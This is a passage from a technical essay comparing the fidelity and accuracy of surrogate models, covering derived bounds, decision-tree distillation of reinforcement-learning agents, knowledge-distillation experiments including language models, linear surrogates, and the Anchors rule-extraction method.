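| Black box is wrong | 1 − *a* − *w* (both wrong) | *w* (surrogate right) |

Adding up the groups where the models agree gives fidelity, and adding up those where the surrogate is right gives its accuracy:

$$\text{fidelity}(g,f) = 1 - r - w, \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \text{accuracy}(f) - r + w$$

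The two models' accuracies differ by the gap between *r* and *w*, which can't be larger than their sum. Therefore

$$\big|\,\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f)\,\big| \;\le\; 1 - \text{fidelity}(g,f)$$

A surrogate with 94% fidelity to the bank's black box must be between 84% and 96% accurate. The surrogate that clears all 60 false flags reaches 96%, because it disagrees with the black box only where the black box is wrong. A surrogate that disagreed only where the black box is right would be 84% accurate.

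A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy add up to 1 + *a* − 2*r*. For the bank, this sum cannot exceed 190%, so no surrogate can score above 95% on both. A surrogate that predicted every outcome correctly would have a fidelity of exactly 90%, the black box's own accuracy. The trade-off shrinks as the black box becomes more accurate.

Suppose the bank trains two small decision trees, Tree A on the black box's outputs and Tree B on the true outcomes of past loans.

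| | Correct predictions it reverses (*r*) | Mistakes it corrects (*w*) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 4.5% | 1.5% | 94% | 87% |
| Tree B | 5.5% | 6.5% | 88% | 91% |

Tree A matches the black box more often, but Tree B is more accurate. If the bank replaced Tree B's answer with the black box's wherever they differ, Tree B would gain 55 correct predictions and lose 65, so its accuracy would fall from 91% to 90%. Zhou described this case when he wrote that rules more accurate than the network must drop to the network's accuracy to reach 100% fidelity. Full fidelity would instead raise Tree A's accuracy from 87% to 90%.

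Even for Tree B, reducing *r* improves both scores, so the conflict comes only from *w*. If the bank changed only the 55 answers where the tree is wrong and the black box is right, fidelity would rise to 93.5% and accuracy to 96.5%. In practice, the bank can't identify those applicants until their loans have ended, and listing them as exceptions would make the tree longer.

The bank also can't expect to correct all 100 of the black box's mistakes. If two applicants have identical records and only one defaults, every model that relies only on those records misjudges one of them. A tree can correct some of the black box's mistakes by luck on one set of applicants, but it will reliably correct mistakes on new applicants only where the black box errs systematically.

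For two-class problems, readers can calculate *r* and *w* from published scores. In his thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied Trepan to a network that predicted whether the dollar–mark exchange rate would rise or fall. The network was right on 61.6% of test days and Trepan's tree on 60.6%, and they agreed on roughly 80%. So *r* was about 10.5% and *w* about 9.5%, and the tree was right on nearly half of the days when they disagreed. Even with a fidelity of only 80%, the tree was just one percentage point less accurate than the network, because the network was itself wrong so often.

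### More than two classes, and amounts

With three or more classes, a surrogate's prediction can differ from the black box's wrong prediction and still be wrong. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into those who will repay on time, repay late or default. If the black box predicts "late" for someone who defaults and the surrogate predicts "on time", the surrogate loses fidelity without gaining accuracy.

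So *w* splits into corrections, *w*<sub>c</sub>, and new errors, *w*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\text{fidelity}(g,f) = 1 - r - w_c - w_e, \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \text{accuracy}(f) - r + w_c$$

The bound on the difference in accuracy still holds, but a given loss of fidelity may now bring a smaller gain in accuracy, or none. The published scores also give too few equations for readers to work out the three shares.

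The bound fails when the models predict amounts and the evaluator uses *R*². In Eshbaugh's experiment with insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, only 0.08 short of perfect, but its *R*² against the real costs was 0.20 below the network's. This happens because *R*² squares the errors, which makes small ones look smaller. With 0.08 of the variance unexplained, the surrogate's predictions typically differ from the network's by 28% of the standard deviation.

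A similar bound does hold for typical errors measured as the square root of the average squared error. If the black box is typically off by €300 and the surrogate typically differs from it by €200, the surrogate's typical error must be between €100 and €500.

### Choosing the score by the purpose

Zhou traced the dilemma to a confusion between replacing a network and explaining it. He would drop fidelity and keep the other three criteria if the rules were meant to replace the network, but drop accuracy if they were meant to explain it. In an explanation, he considered rules more accurate than the network undesirable because they can't show how it works.

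By this rule, the bank should choose Tree B to replace its black box and Tree A to explain it. The rule also applies to the two configurations of Zhou's own algorithm. He considered an accurate, readable model the main goal of rule extraction, so he preferred the configuration that produced more accurate rules.

Many researchers still don't make clear whether their surrogate is meant to replace the original model or explain it. Bonasera and Carrizosa note that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. That comparison is right if the rules will replace the ensemble, but it gives little support to a claim that the rules explain the ensemble.

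### Agents that act over time

In the loan example, a prediction about one applicant doesn't affect who applies next. An agent, such as a program that drives a car, chooses an action in each situation (the state), and that action helps determine the next state. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to maximize the total reward they collect, called the return.

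Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees with Zhou's argument and argues that the problem is worse for agents. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for an agent, because there is no record of the correct action in each state. The nearest substitute is the return the surrogate gets when it controls the car itself. But a surrogate that gets a high return may behave nothing like a black box that drives badly, and two very different policies can get the same return.

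Fidelity becomes ambiguous too, because the evaluator has to decide which states to measure it on. Bewley distinguishes the states the black box visits, those the surrogate visits when it is in control, and those the evaluator selects as especially important. A surrogate can score differently on each set.

Small disagreements can add up quickly. Suppose a surrogate picks a different action from the black box in a random 1% of the states the black box visits. Over 200 steps, the chance that it departs from the black box at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. After that it may enter states the black box never visited, and the 99% fidelity score doesn't measure how it behaves there.

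Bewley illustrates the problem with four earlier projects:

- Coppens and colleagues fitted a tree to an agent that played a Mario game, using the agent's own states. As they made the tree larger, its reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's. Going from a depth of six to seven doubled the tree's size without improving its reward.
- In a project of his own, Bewley and his co-authors fitted trees to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policies on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.
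- Bastani and colleagues trained a tree on the states that it visited itself. It earned more than a tree trained on the black box's states. They then analysed the tree to prove that the black box was stable and robust, which Bewley considers debatable if the two visit different states.
- Nageshrao and colleagues fitted rules to a controller that follows the car in front, then compared the two sets of actions moment by moment. By any given moment, the two controllers may have reached different states, so different actions don't prove that they would act differently in the same one.

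The driving result is the most striking, though crashes are only a rough proxy for return. It also suggests that the last fraction of a percent of fidelity is not always worth having.

Later experiments have also found that the more faithful surrogate can perform worse. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted surrogates to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. The agent was one of the weaker ones in the study, which made its return easier to beat.

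A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network can perform much better or much worse than the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares the two on seven control tasks. On one version of a landing task, the tree's average reward was 233 and the network's was 149. On a simulated running robot, the tree earned 5,023 and the network earned 8,898. On the other five tasks, the two earned about the same, allowing for variation between runs.

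Some disagreements between a surrogate and its model hardly matter. Craven extracted a tree with only four decision nodes from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated building. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4% to 91.9% of states, depending on the pattern of traffic. Most of the disagreements were in states where the network gave stopping and continuing nearly the same value, so by its estimates, choosing the other action would make little difference.

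Researchers have fitted surrogates to different sets of states. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted their surrogates for the game Ms. Pac-Man to 36 points on the boundaries between actions. In the later *ReShap* study, Qian and colleagues used every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes, so that the surrogates would reflect what it actually did.

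*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger, which repeatedly collects states from both the agent and a surrogate decision tree, then refits the tree to the agent's choices. This suits a tree that will replace the agent, because the tree learns what the agent would do in situations created by its own mistakes. But if the tree is meant to explain the agent, a small one may use some of its few branches on states the agent never reaches.

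The choice between fidelity and accuracy matters most when a safety claim depends on it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes fitting decision trees to neural policies for verification and measuring the trees' fidelity on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. If the trees will control the agents, the operator needs a proof about the trees, and their fidelity to the networks doesn't matter. If the networks stay in control, even very high fidelity on a sample doesn't rule out a dangerous state where the tree is safe and the network isn't.

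### Whether a compromise can make sense

Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals, so users should pick one score and maximise it. This is good advice for users with only one of these goals, but some have both.

Suppose the bank keeps its black box, uses a tree to explain rejections to applicants, and wants a readable model to make decisions when the black box is out of service. Following Zhou, it could use Tree A for the explanations and Tree B as the fallback. That is probably the best solution if the bank has the resources, but staff would have to learn and check two trees. The trees would also give different answers for at least 60 of the 1,000 applicants, and possibly as many as 180.

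If the bank can maintain only one tree, it needs a way to weigh the two scores. Let *λ* be the weight on accuracy and 1 − *λ* the weight on fidelity. Substituting the two-class formulas gives

$$\lambda\,\text{accuracy}(g) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{fidelity}(g,f) = \text{constant} - r + (2\lambda - 1)\,w$$

The constant depends only on *λ* and the black box's accuracy. Reversing a correct prediction always lowers the tree's score. Correcting a mistake raises the score if accuracy has more than half the weight, lowers it if accuracy has less, and has no effect if the weights are equal. With equal weights, Tree A scores higher because it reverses fewer correct predictions. Tree B scores higher only when accuracy has more than 60% of the weight.

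The bank can derive the weight from how it will use the tree. Suppose the tree decides 5% of applications as a fallback and explains the black box's decisions on the rest. If a wrong decision is as harmful as a wrong explanation, *λ* is 0.05 and the bank should choose Tree A. If a wrong decision is 50 times as harmful, *λ* is about 0.72 and it should choose Tree B. These figures are guesses, but the calculation is coherent, so the claim that no compromise can make sense is too strong. Zhou and Bewley's argument is stronger against researchers who combine the scores without saying what the model is for.

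Fidelity can also matter for a replacement. *When stakes are high* (2020) presents a method for replacing an insurer's complex model with a simpler one, and scores the result on accuracy, fidelity and interpretability. By Zhou's rule, the fidelity score is irrelevant. But an insurer may want to avoid sudden changes in what its customers pay, and fidelity indicates how disruptive the switch would be. (A company can also divide the decisions between a simple model and a black box, which raises separate questions.)

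The conflict is also much weaker when the black box predicts better than every available simple model. Then *r* exceeds *w* for each simple model, so with two classes, most of that model's disagreements with the black box are its own errors. Correcting those errors would improve both fidelity and accuracy.

Craven tested Trepan on six problems, which he chose because neural networks did better on them than ordinary decision trees. He compared the trees Trepan fitted to the networks with the trees two standard algorithms fitted directly to the data. On the telephone-fault problem, the black box was a set of 20 networks working together.

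| Problem | Network accuracy | Better of the two data-fitted trees | Tree fitted to the network | Its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
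| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

Trepan's tree, which was fitted to the network, was more accurate than both data-fitted trees on five of the six problems, and on three of those the difference from both was statistically significant. The table gives no fidelity for the data-fitted trees, but the bound gives a maximum for heart disease. The more accurate of the two was 8.3 percentage points less accurate than the network, so its fidelity could be at most 91.7%. Trepan's tree had a fidelity of 96.0%, so it was both more faithful and more accurate.

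The extra data may explain part of this advantage. Trepan can generate new cases and use the network to label them, and Craven set it to use 10,000 cases to choose each split, far more than the heart-disease data set contains. When he removed the generated cases, fidelity clearly fell on three of the six problems, including heart disease, but rose on the telephone-fault problem.

Even when the black box is more accurate than every simple model, the most faithful tree, which has the smallest *r* + *w*, may not be the most accurate one, which has the smallest *r* − *w*. With the bank's black box, a tree with *r* = 5% and *w* = 1% has a fidelity of 94% and an accuracy of 86%. Another with *r* = 7% and *w* = 4% has a lower fidelity, 89%, but a higher accuracy, 87%.

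A bank that wants to replace a black box may therefore do well to fit a tree to the black box's outputs, as researchers do when they distil large networks into small ones. The black box's probabilities can give the tree information about which past cases were close calls, which is missing from a record of who defaulted. Bewley allows for this use of a black box as an intermediate step. The bank should still choose between the finished trees by their accuracy.

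## Whether higher fidelity brings higher accuracy in experiments

Most of the evidence on this question comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student model is trained on the output probabilities of a teacher model. The teacher corresponds to the black box and the student to the surrogate. The student is usually another neural network that is hard to interpret, but the experiments are still relevant because accuracy and fidelity depend only on a model's outputs.

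### What the student learns from

A student model can learn from a photograph's label only that it shows a fox. A teacher model might give the photograph raw scores of 6 for fox, 2 for wolf and 0 for bicycle, which convert to probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The student can then learn that this fox looks more like a wolf than a bicycle. But the two small probabilities hardly affect training, so designers often divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%.

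Hinton and colleagues proposed the standard training objective in 2015. It combines the true labels with the teacher's probabilities:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad L_{\text{teacher}} = -\tau^2 \sum_{c} p_f^{(\tau)}(c \mid x)\,\log p_g^{(\tau)}(c \mid x)$$

The first term penalises the student for giving the true label a low probability, and the second for differing from the teacher's probabilities at temperature *τ*. The designer chooses the weight *α*. Stanton and colleagues set it to 0 in their main experiments, so they distilled their students without using true labels.

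### Identical networks and ensembles

The researchers began with an easy case, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on only 200 images so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 84% to 86% of test images correctly. A student of the same design then learned from the teacher's outputs on a far larger set of images. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and was equally accurate, apart from variation between trials.

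The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, a common design for image recognition. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images, labelled by the teacher, to the student's training set. Adding more images raised the student's agreement with the teacher on test images, although it stayed below 80%. But the student's accuracy, which was higher than the teacher's when few images were added, fell towards the teacher's as more were added.

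They then replaced the single teacher with an ensemble that averaged the predictions of three ResNet-56 networks, and kept the same kind of student. Agreement again rose with more images, and this time accuracy rose slightly too.

The bound derived earlier implies that the student's accuracy must approach the teacher's as their agreement approaches 100%. Reaching full agreement would therefore lower the accuracy of a student that started out more accurate than its teacher and raise the accuracy of one that started out less accurate. A single ResNet-56 teacher was no more accurate than its student, but the ensemble teacher was.

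The same pattern appears in the results on IMDB film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each row, the student has the same design as the teacher's networks.

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
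| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The film reviews have only two classes, so student and teacher can disagree only when one is right and the other wrong, and the two-class identity gives the share of each case. With one network as teacher, the student alone was right on 7.3% of reviews and the teacher alone on 6.3%. With five networks as teacher, the shares were 4.1% and 5.1%. Copying the teacher exactly would therefore have lowered the first student's accuracy by one percentage point and raised the second's by about the same amount.

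The rows can't show the effect of fidelity alone on accuracy, because the teacher also changes from row to row. A larger ensemble is both more accurate and easier to imitate.

### Why a better teacher is not enough

At full fidelity, a student is exactly as accurate as its teacher, so a better teacher produces a better student. But none of the CIFAR-100 students came near full fidelity on test images, and at 85% agreement, a student that copies a better teacher more closely can still be less accurate.

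Stanton and colleagues found a case in which higher fidelity came with lower accuracy. They split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained ensemble teachers on the first. One student learned from the teacher's outputs on that half, and another from its outputs on the unused half. The second student agreed with the teacher more often but was less accurate. Their explanation is that its fidelity had not improved enough to raise its accuracy too. A student that learned from both halves did best overall.

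With a five-network teacher, the best methods of altering or adding training images for accuracy also differed from the best ones for fidelity. Even the most faithful student agreed with the teacher on only 86% of test images. Students distilled from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as much, so most of that agreement probably came from both models being right.

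Students of the same size as their teacher could in principle match it exactly, but training didn't produce an exact match. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend containing 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100%, but a blend containing 25% wasn't enough.

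The remaining disagreements between student and teacher also follow a pattern. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that students usually exaggerate their teacher's confidence, even on training data and even when the two networks have the same design. Such disagreements need not reduce accuracy the way random errors would.

Adding the true labels to the training objective made the student more accurate but no more faithful when teacher and student had the same design. With ensemble teachers, a weight of 0.1 on the labels helped slightly, but most larger weights lowered both accuracy and fidelity. A bank therefore can't assume that fitting a surrogate partly to past defaults will improve it if the black box predicts much better than the surrogate.

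Higher fidelity improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, more reliably than it improved accuracy. Among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated. A lender that sets interest rates by the predicted risk of default might value better calibration more than an extra point of accuracy.

### Later distillation experiments

In most later experiments, fidelity and accuracy rise together when the teacher is clearly better. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) distilled a 50-layer network into an 18-layer one on ImageNet, varying the weight given to the teacher's outputs. It also distilled students from a random teacher as a control.

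| Weight on the teacher | Accuracy, real teacher | Disagreement, real teacher | Accuracy, random teacher | Disagreement, random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no distillation) | 68.0% | 26.4% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 68.7% | 25.6% | 68.4% | 25.9% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 23.9% | 67.0% | 27.4% |
| 0.9 | 70.3% | 23.5% | 64.2% | 30.8% |

Disagreement is always measured against the real teacher. At a weight of 0.1, the random teacher improved accuracy by more than half as much as the real teacher did, so a small gain after distillation is poor evidence that the student learned anything from its teacher. At the higher weights, the random teacher lowered accuracy, so the gain from the real teacher is much stronger evidence that the student learned from it.

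*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, with small data sets, fidelity on test cases had a strong positive correlation with the improvement from distillation. Its teachers and students had the same design, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment. The two results can be reconciled if the teachers in the 2025 paper had learned from more data than the students. A network trained on more data can be more accurate than another of the same design, so a student with few examples has more to gain from a teacher that had many.

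In a particle physics experiment, raising a student model's fidelity to its teacher corrected some mistakes and introduced others. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled large models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from teacher to student in all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average, and removed many more mistakes than it added. But on jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

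The overall accuracies of two models can therefore hide cases where copying the black box makes the surrogate less accurate. If the bank's black box predicts well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed, making the surrogate more faithful could make it more accurate for the first group and less accurate for the second.

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves a result about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training cases and its error on new ones. Under technical assumptions, a student whose training stays close to the teacher's has a similar gap. If the teacher's gap is large, the student can have a much smaller one only by diverging further from the teacher. This fits the CIFAR-100 experiment, but a bound on the gap doesn't determine which of two students will be more accurate.

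### Language models

A student language model that writes out its working before it answers can copy its teacher's final answers, working, or both. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured the two kinds of copying separately in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the teachers had 3 to 14 billion. The 19 tasks were six sets of maths problems, eight of commonsense questions and five of open-ended instructions.

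They compared each distilled student with the same model fine-tuned on the task without a teacher. They used three distillation methods. The first trains the student on the teacher's written answers, the second trains it to match the teacher's probabilities, and the third has the student write some answers and learn from the teacher's probabilities for them. The table gives the average accuracy of the Qwen students, each with its best combination of teacher and method.

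| Student's parameters | Maths, no teacher | Maths, distilled | Commonsense, no teacher | Commonsense, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 52.8% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 67.5% | 74.9% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.5% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 80.8% |
| 7 billion | 77.8% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 85.3% |

Looking only at the best combination of teacher and method overstates the benefit of distillation. The smallest student gained 10.4 points in maths with its best combination, but 6.6 on average across all nine. The largest student averaged 77.7% over three methods, slightly below its score without a teacher.

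The gains are largest where the teacher is furthest ahead of the student. The 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.4% in maths, 26.5 points above the smallest student but only 1.5 above the largest. But a stronger teacher didn't always produce a better student. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did best in maths with the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

Ramesh and colleagues then tested whether the students that agreed most often with their teachers' final answers also gained the most from distillation. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation ranged from −0.09 to −0.63 on the six maths sets and was statistically significant on two of them. On the commonsense sets, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. The researchers suggest that effective students depart from their teachers.

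Differences in student size may explain much of this. The correlations appear to pool students of all sizes, and larger students gained less from distillation, with a correlation of −0.66 in maths. Larger students can also agree with the teacher more often because they are right more often. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smallest student gave the same answer as the largest teacher 35.0% of the time after distillation. The largest student was right on at least 71.0% of these problems and the teacher on 75.4%, so they must have agreed on the right answer at least 46% of the time. If larger students agree more and gain less, the pooled correlation can be negative even if closer imitation helps every student.

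Ramesh and colleagues write that agreement falls as students get larger, but given the accuracy figures they report, this cannot be true of the smallest and largest students on GSM8K. Comparing a single student before and after distillation also gives no sign that imitation harms accuracy. On another maths set, MultiArith, distillation raised the smallest student's agreement with the largest teacher from 73.7% to 84.7%, and the student's accuracy rose from 76.2% to at least 86.2% with all three methods. The higher accuracy could have caused the higher agreement as easily as the reverse.

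The student models did depend on their teachers' outputs. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teachers' raw scores, the smallest student's average in maths fell from 55.9% to 5.9% with one teacher.

The researchers compared the models' working using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Distillation raised the score somewhat, for example from 47.3 to 51.4 out of 100 for the smallest student on GSM8K. But the score did not correlate significantly with the gain in accuracy on any of the maths sets.

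BLEU is a doubtful measure of reasoning, as the paper's own examples show. In one, the student's working follows the teacher's but confuses 33 with 37. In another, it calculates 28 × 4 as 56. Both answers are wrong but score highly because nearly all the words match. In a third, the student reaches the right answer by entirely different steps. BLEU would also give a low score to a student that followed the teacher's reasoning in its own words.

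Ramesh and colleagues compared BLEU with the similarity of sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found a correlation of 0.97, so the choice between the two scores probably matters little. This agreement doesn't show that either score detects wrong steps, since changing one number in a long solution may barely affect its embedding. The weak correlation between BLEU and accuracy may therefore reflect BLEU's limits more than a lack of benefit to students from copying their teachers' reasoning.

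A student model's good answers are weak evidence that it has kept the teacher's other properties. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report what it loses, rather than rely on the score the student retains.

### Linear surrogates and the insurance result

A linear surrogate is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much accuracy it should lose. Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, described earlier, is a good test of this calculation because his surrogate predicted the real costs much worse than a linear model fitted to them directly (an *R*² of 0.67 against 0.78).

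Let *g* be the surrogate and *h* the linear model fitted to the real costs, *y*. Assume that both are exact least-squares fits with an intercept and the same inputs, and that fitting and scoring use the same distribution of cases. The errors of *h* are then uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs. The difference *h* − *g* is itself such a function, so the squared errors add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-h)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-g)^2\big]$$

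The difference *h* − *g* is also the prediction of a linear model fitted to the network's errors, *y* − *f*, so the surrogate's extra error equals the linear part of the network's error.

With Eshbaugh's unrounded figures, the surrogate's extra error is 0.7836 − 0.6659, or about 0.12 of the variance in costs. The network leaves only 0.13 of that variance unexplained, so nearly nine-tenths of its error would be a linear function of inputs such as age and smoking. Adding a linear model of those errors to the network's output would raise *R*² from 0.87 to over 0.98. It would be surprising if a network trained on these data had failed to fit such a simple pattern.

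The most likely explanation is a copying mistake. An earlier version of the paper, *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), gives 0.6659 in the text but 0.7835 for the same surrogate in its results table. A second table reports an average of 0.7832 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. The results table does include 0.6659, but as the surrogate's fidelity on a different data set, about the strength of concrete. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, and the later version still has 0.67.

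| Data set | Network | Linear model fitted to the truth | Linear surrogate | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic curve | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

All four columns are *R*² values. With the corrected figure, the insurance surrogate predicts as well as the linear model fitted to the costs, so a company would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the surrogate over that model as a replacement. The correction also reduces the network's lead over the surrogate from 0.20 to 0.08, which is about the same as the surrogate's shortfall in fidelity. The experiment is therefore no longer a good example of a faithful surrogate that predicts much worse than another model of the same form.

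In the abstract of the later version, Eshbaugh claims that high-fidelity surrogates in several cases do worse than linear models trained on the data. The tables support this only weakly, since the differences on the concrete and housing data are about 0.01. Under the assumptions above, a linear surrogate can never beat a linear model trained on the data, but it does nearly as well whenever the network's errors have little linear pattern.

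His other conclusion is better supported. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but is no more accurate than an ordinary linear model, because the network's advantage comes from patterns that no linear model can express. Craven's trees, by contrast, could be more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data, because tree-growing algorithms, unlike least squares, don't find the best possible model of their kind.

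The calculation no longer applies when the test cases come from a different distribution. The later version of Eshbaugh's paper reports the California models' errors on cases like the training data and on cases from the low and high tails. The errors below are root mean squared errors, converted to dollars.

| Test cases | Surrogate's fidelity (*R*²) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
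|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | about 0.65 | $51,900 | $71,800 |
| Low tail | 0.29 | $54,800 | $67,600 |
| High tail | about 0.65 | $92,700 | $84,100 |

The surrogate is about equally faithful in the first and last rows, but it predicts worse than the network on ordinary cases and better in the high tail. Copying the network more closely in the high tail would therefore eventually make the surrogate less accurate. In the low tail, fidelity is less than half as high, yet the surrogate's accuracy is closer to the network's than it is on ordinary cases. *R*² may exaggerate that drop in fidelity if the network's predictions vary less there.

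## Precise rules, their coverage and their overall fidelity

A surrogate for the whole black box has to make a prediction for every applicant, even where it copies the black box badly. A rule can cover only the applicants for whom it copies the black box well and make no prediction for the others. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced a popular method of the same name for finding such rules. They had earlier created LIME, whose explanations don't show which other cases they apply to.

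### How Anchors finds a rule

An anchor is a rule whose conditions are all true of the applicant who wants an explanation. The black box must also give nearly everyone who meets those conditions the same prediction as it gives her. The usual threshold is 95%. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which covers everyone.
2. It creates longer candidates by adding one condition at a time, such as "debts exceed half of income". Every condition must be true of the applicant.
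3. It estimates each candidate's rule precision by generating synthetic applicants who meet the conditions and querying the black box about them.
4. It directs its queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who looks for the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The search repeatedly draws one more synthetic applicant for a leading candidate and one for its closest rival, until the rival is unlikely to be better by more than a small tolerance.
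5. It keeps the most precise candidates (ten in the original experiments). If a candidate is almost certainly above the 95% threshold, it counts as an anchor.
6. It extends the surviving candidates and repeats the process, remembering the anchor with the widest coverage so far. It drops any candidate that covers less than this anchor, because further conditions can only shrink a rule's coverage.
7. When no candidates remain, it returns the widest anchor it has found.

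### What the guarantee covers

For an anchor *A*, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{rule precision}(A) \ge \tau\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95 and *δ* to 0.05. Up to 5% of the people who meet a rule's conditions may therefore get a different prediction from the black box. There is also up to a 5% chance that the rule's true precision is below 95% and the search accepted it because of a lucky sample. To show with this confidence that a single rule's precision is at least 95%, a simple test needs 59 matching predictions in a row, or 93 predictions with one mismatch. Anchors needs more because it tests many rules.

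Like rule precision, the guarantee doesn't depend on actual outcomes. It also doesn't rule out a wider anchor, since the search may have dropped the conditions that lead to one. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that several anchors may qualify when a prediction is easy, and that the official software then picks one at random. They also note that the software's default version for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the widest.

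The guarantee also depends on how the search generates synthetic cases. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues take a random row and overwrite the features that appear in the rule, which can break the links between features. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have debts above half their income, and the black box flags them unless they have a guarantor. Only 40 of the 1,000 applicants have a guarantor, and 30 of them have high debts. If Anchors gives high debts to applicants chosen at random, only 4% of them have a guarantor, so the rule "high debts, then default" appears to have a precision of 96% and passes the test. The black box flags 70 of the 100 real applicants with high debts, so the rule's real precision is 70%.

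For text, 95% precision can mean different things in two versions of Anchors. The 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the official software by default gives each of these words a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder for an unknown word. This can produce meaningless sentences, which create the same problem as the impossible applicants described earlier.

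Lopardo and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, an idealised version of Anchors applied to linear text classifiers selects only words that support the prediction, starting with the most influential. Their experiments gave similar results when a language model supplied realistic replacement words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on real cases that the search had not used. The data sets cover income (the Adult data), repeat offending and loans from the Lending Club website. Each table cell gives average rule precision, then average coverage.

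| Data set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6%, 10.7% | 96.2%, 9.7% | 95.6%, 7.6% |
| Repeat offending | 95.8%, 6.8% | 94.8%, 4.8% | 93.4%, 1.1% |
| Loans | 99.7%, 28.6% | 99.3%, 28.4% | 96.7%, 16.6% |

Two of the nine averages are slightly below 95%. The guarantee applies to synthetic cases, so these averages don't contradict it. Coverage varies far more than precision, from about one case in 90 to more than one in four.

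### How coverage and precision determine fidelity

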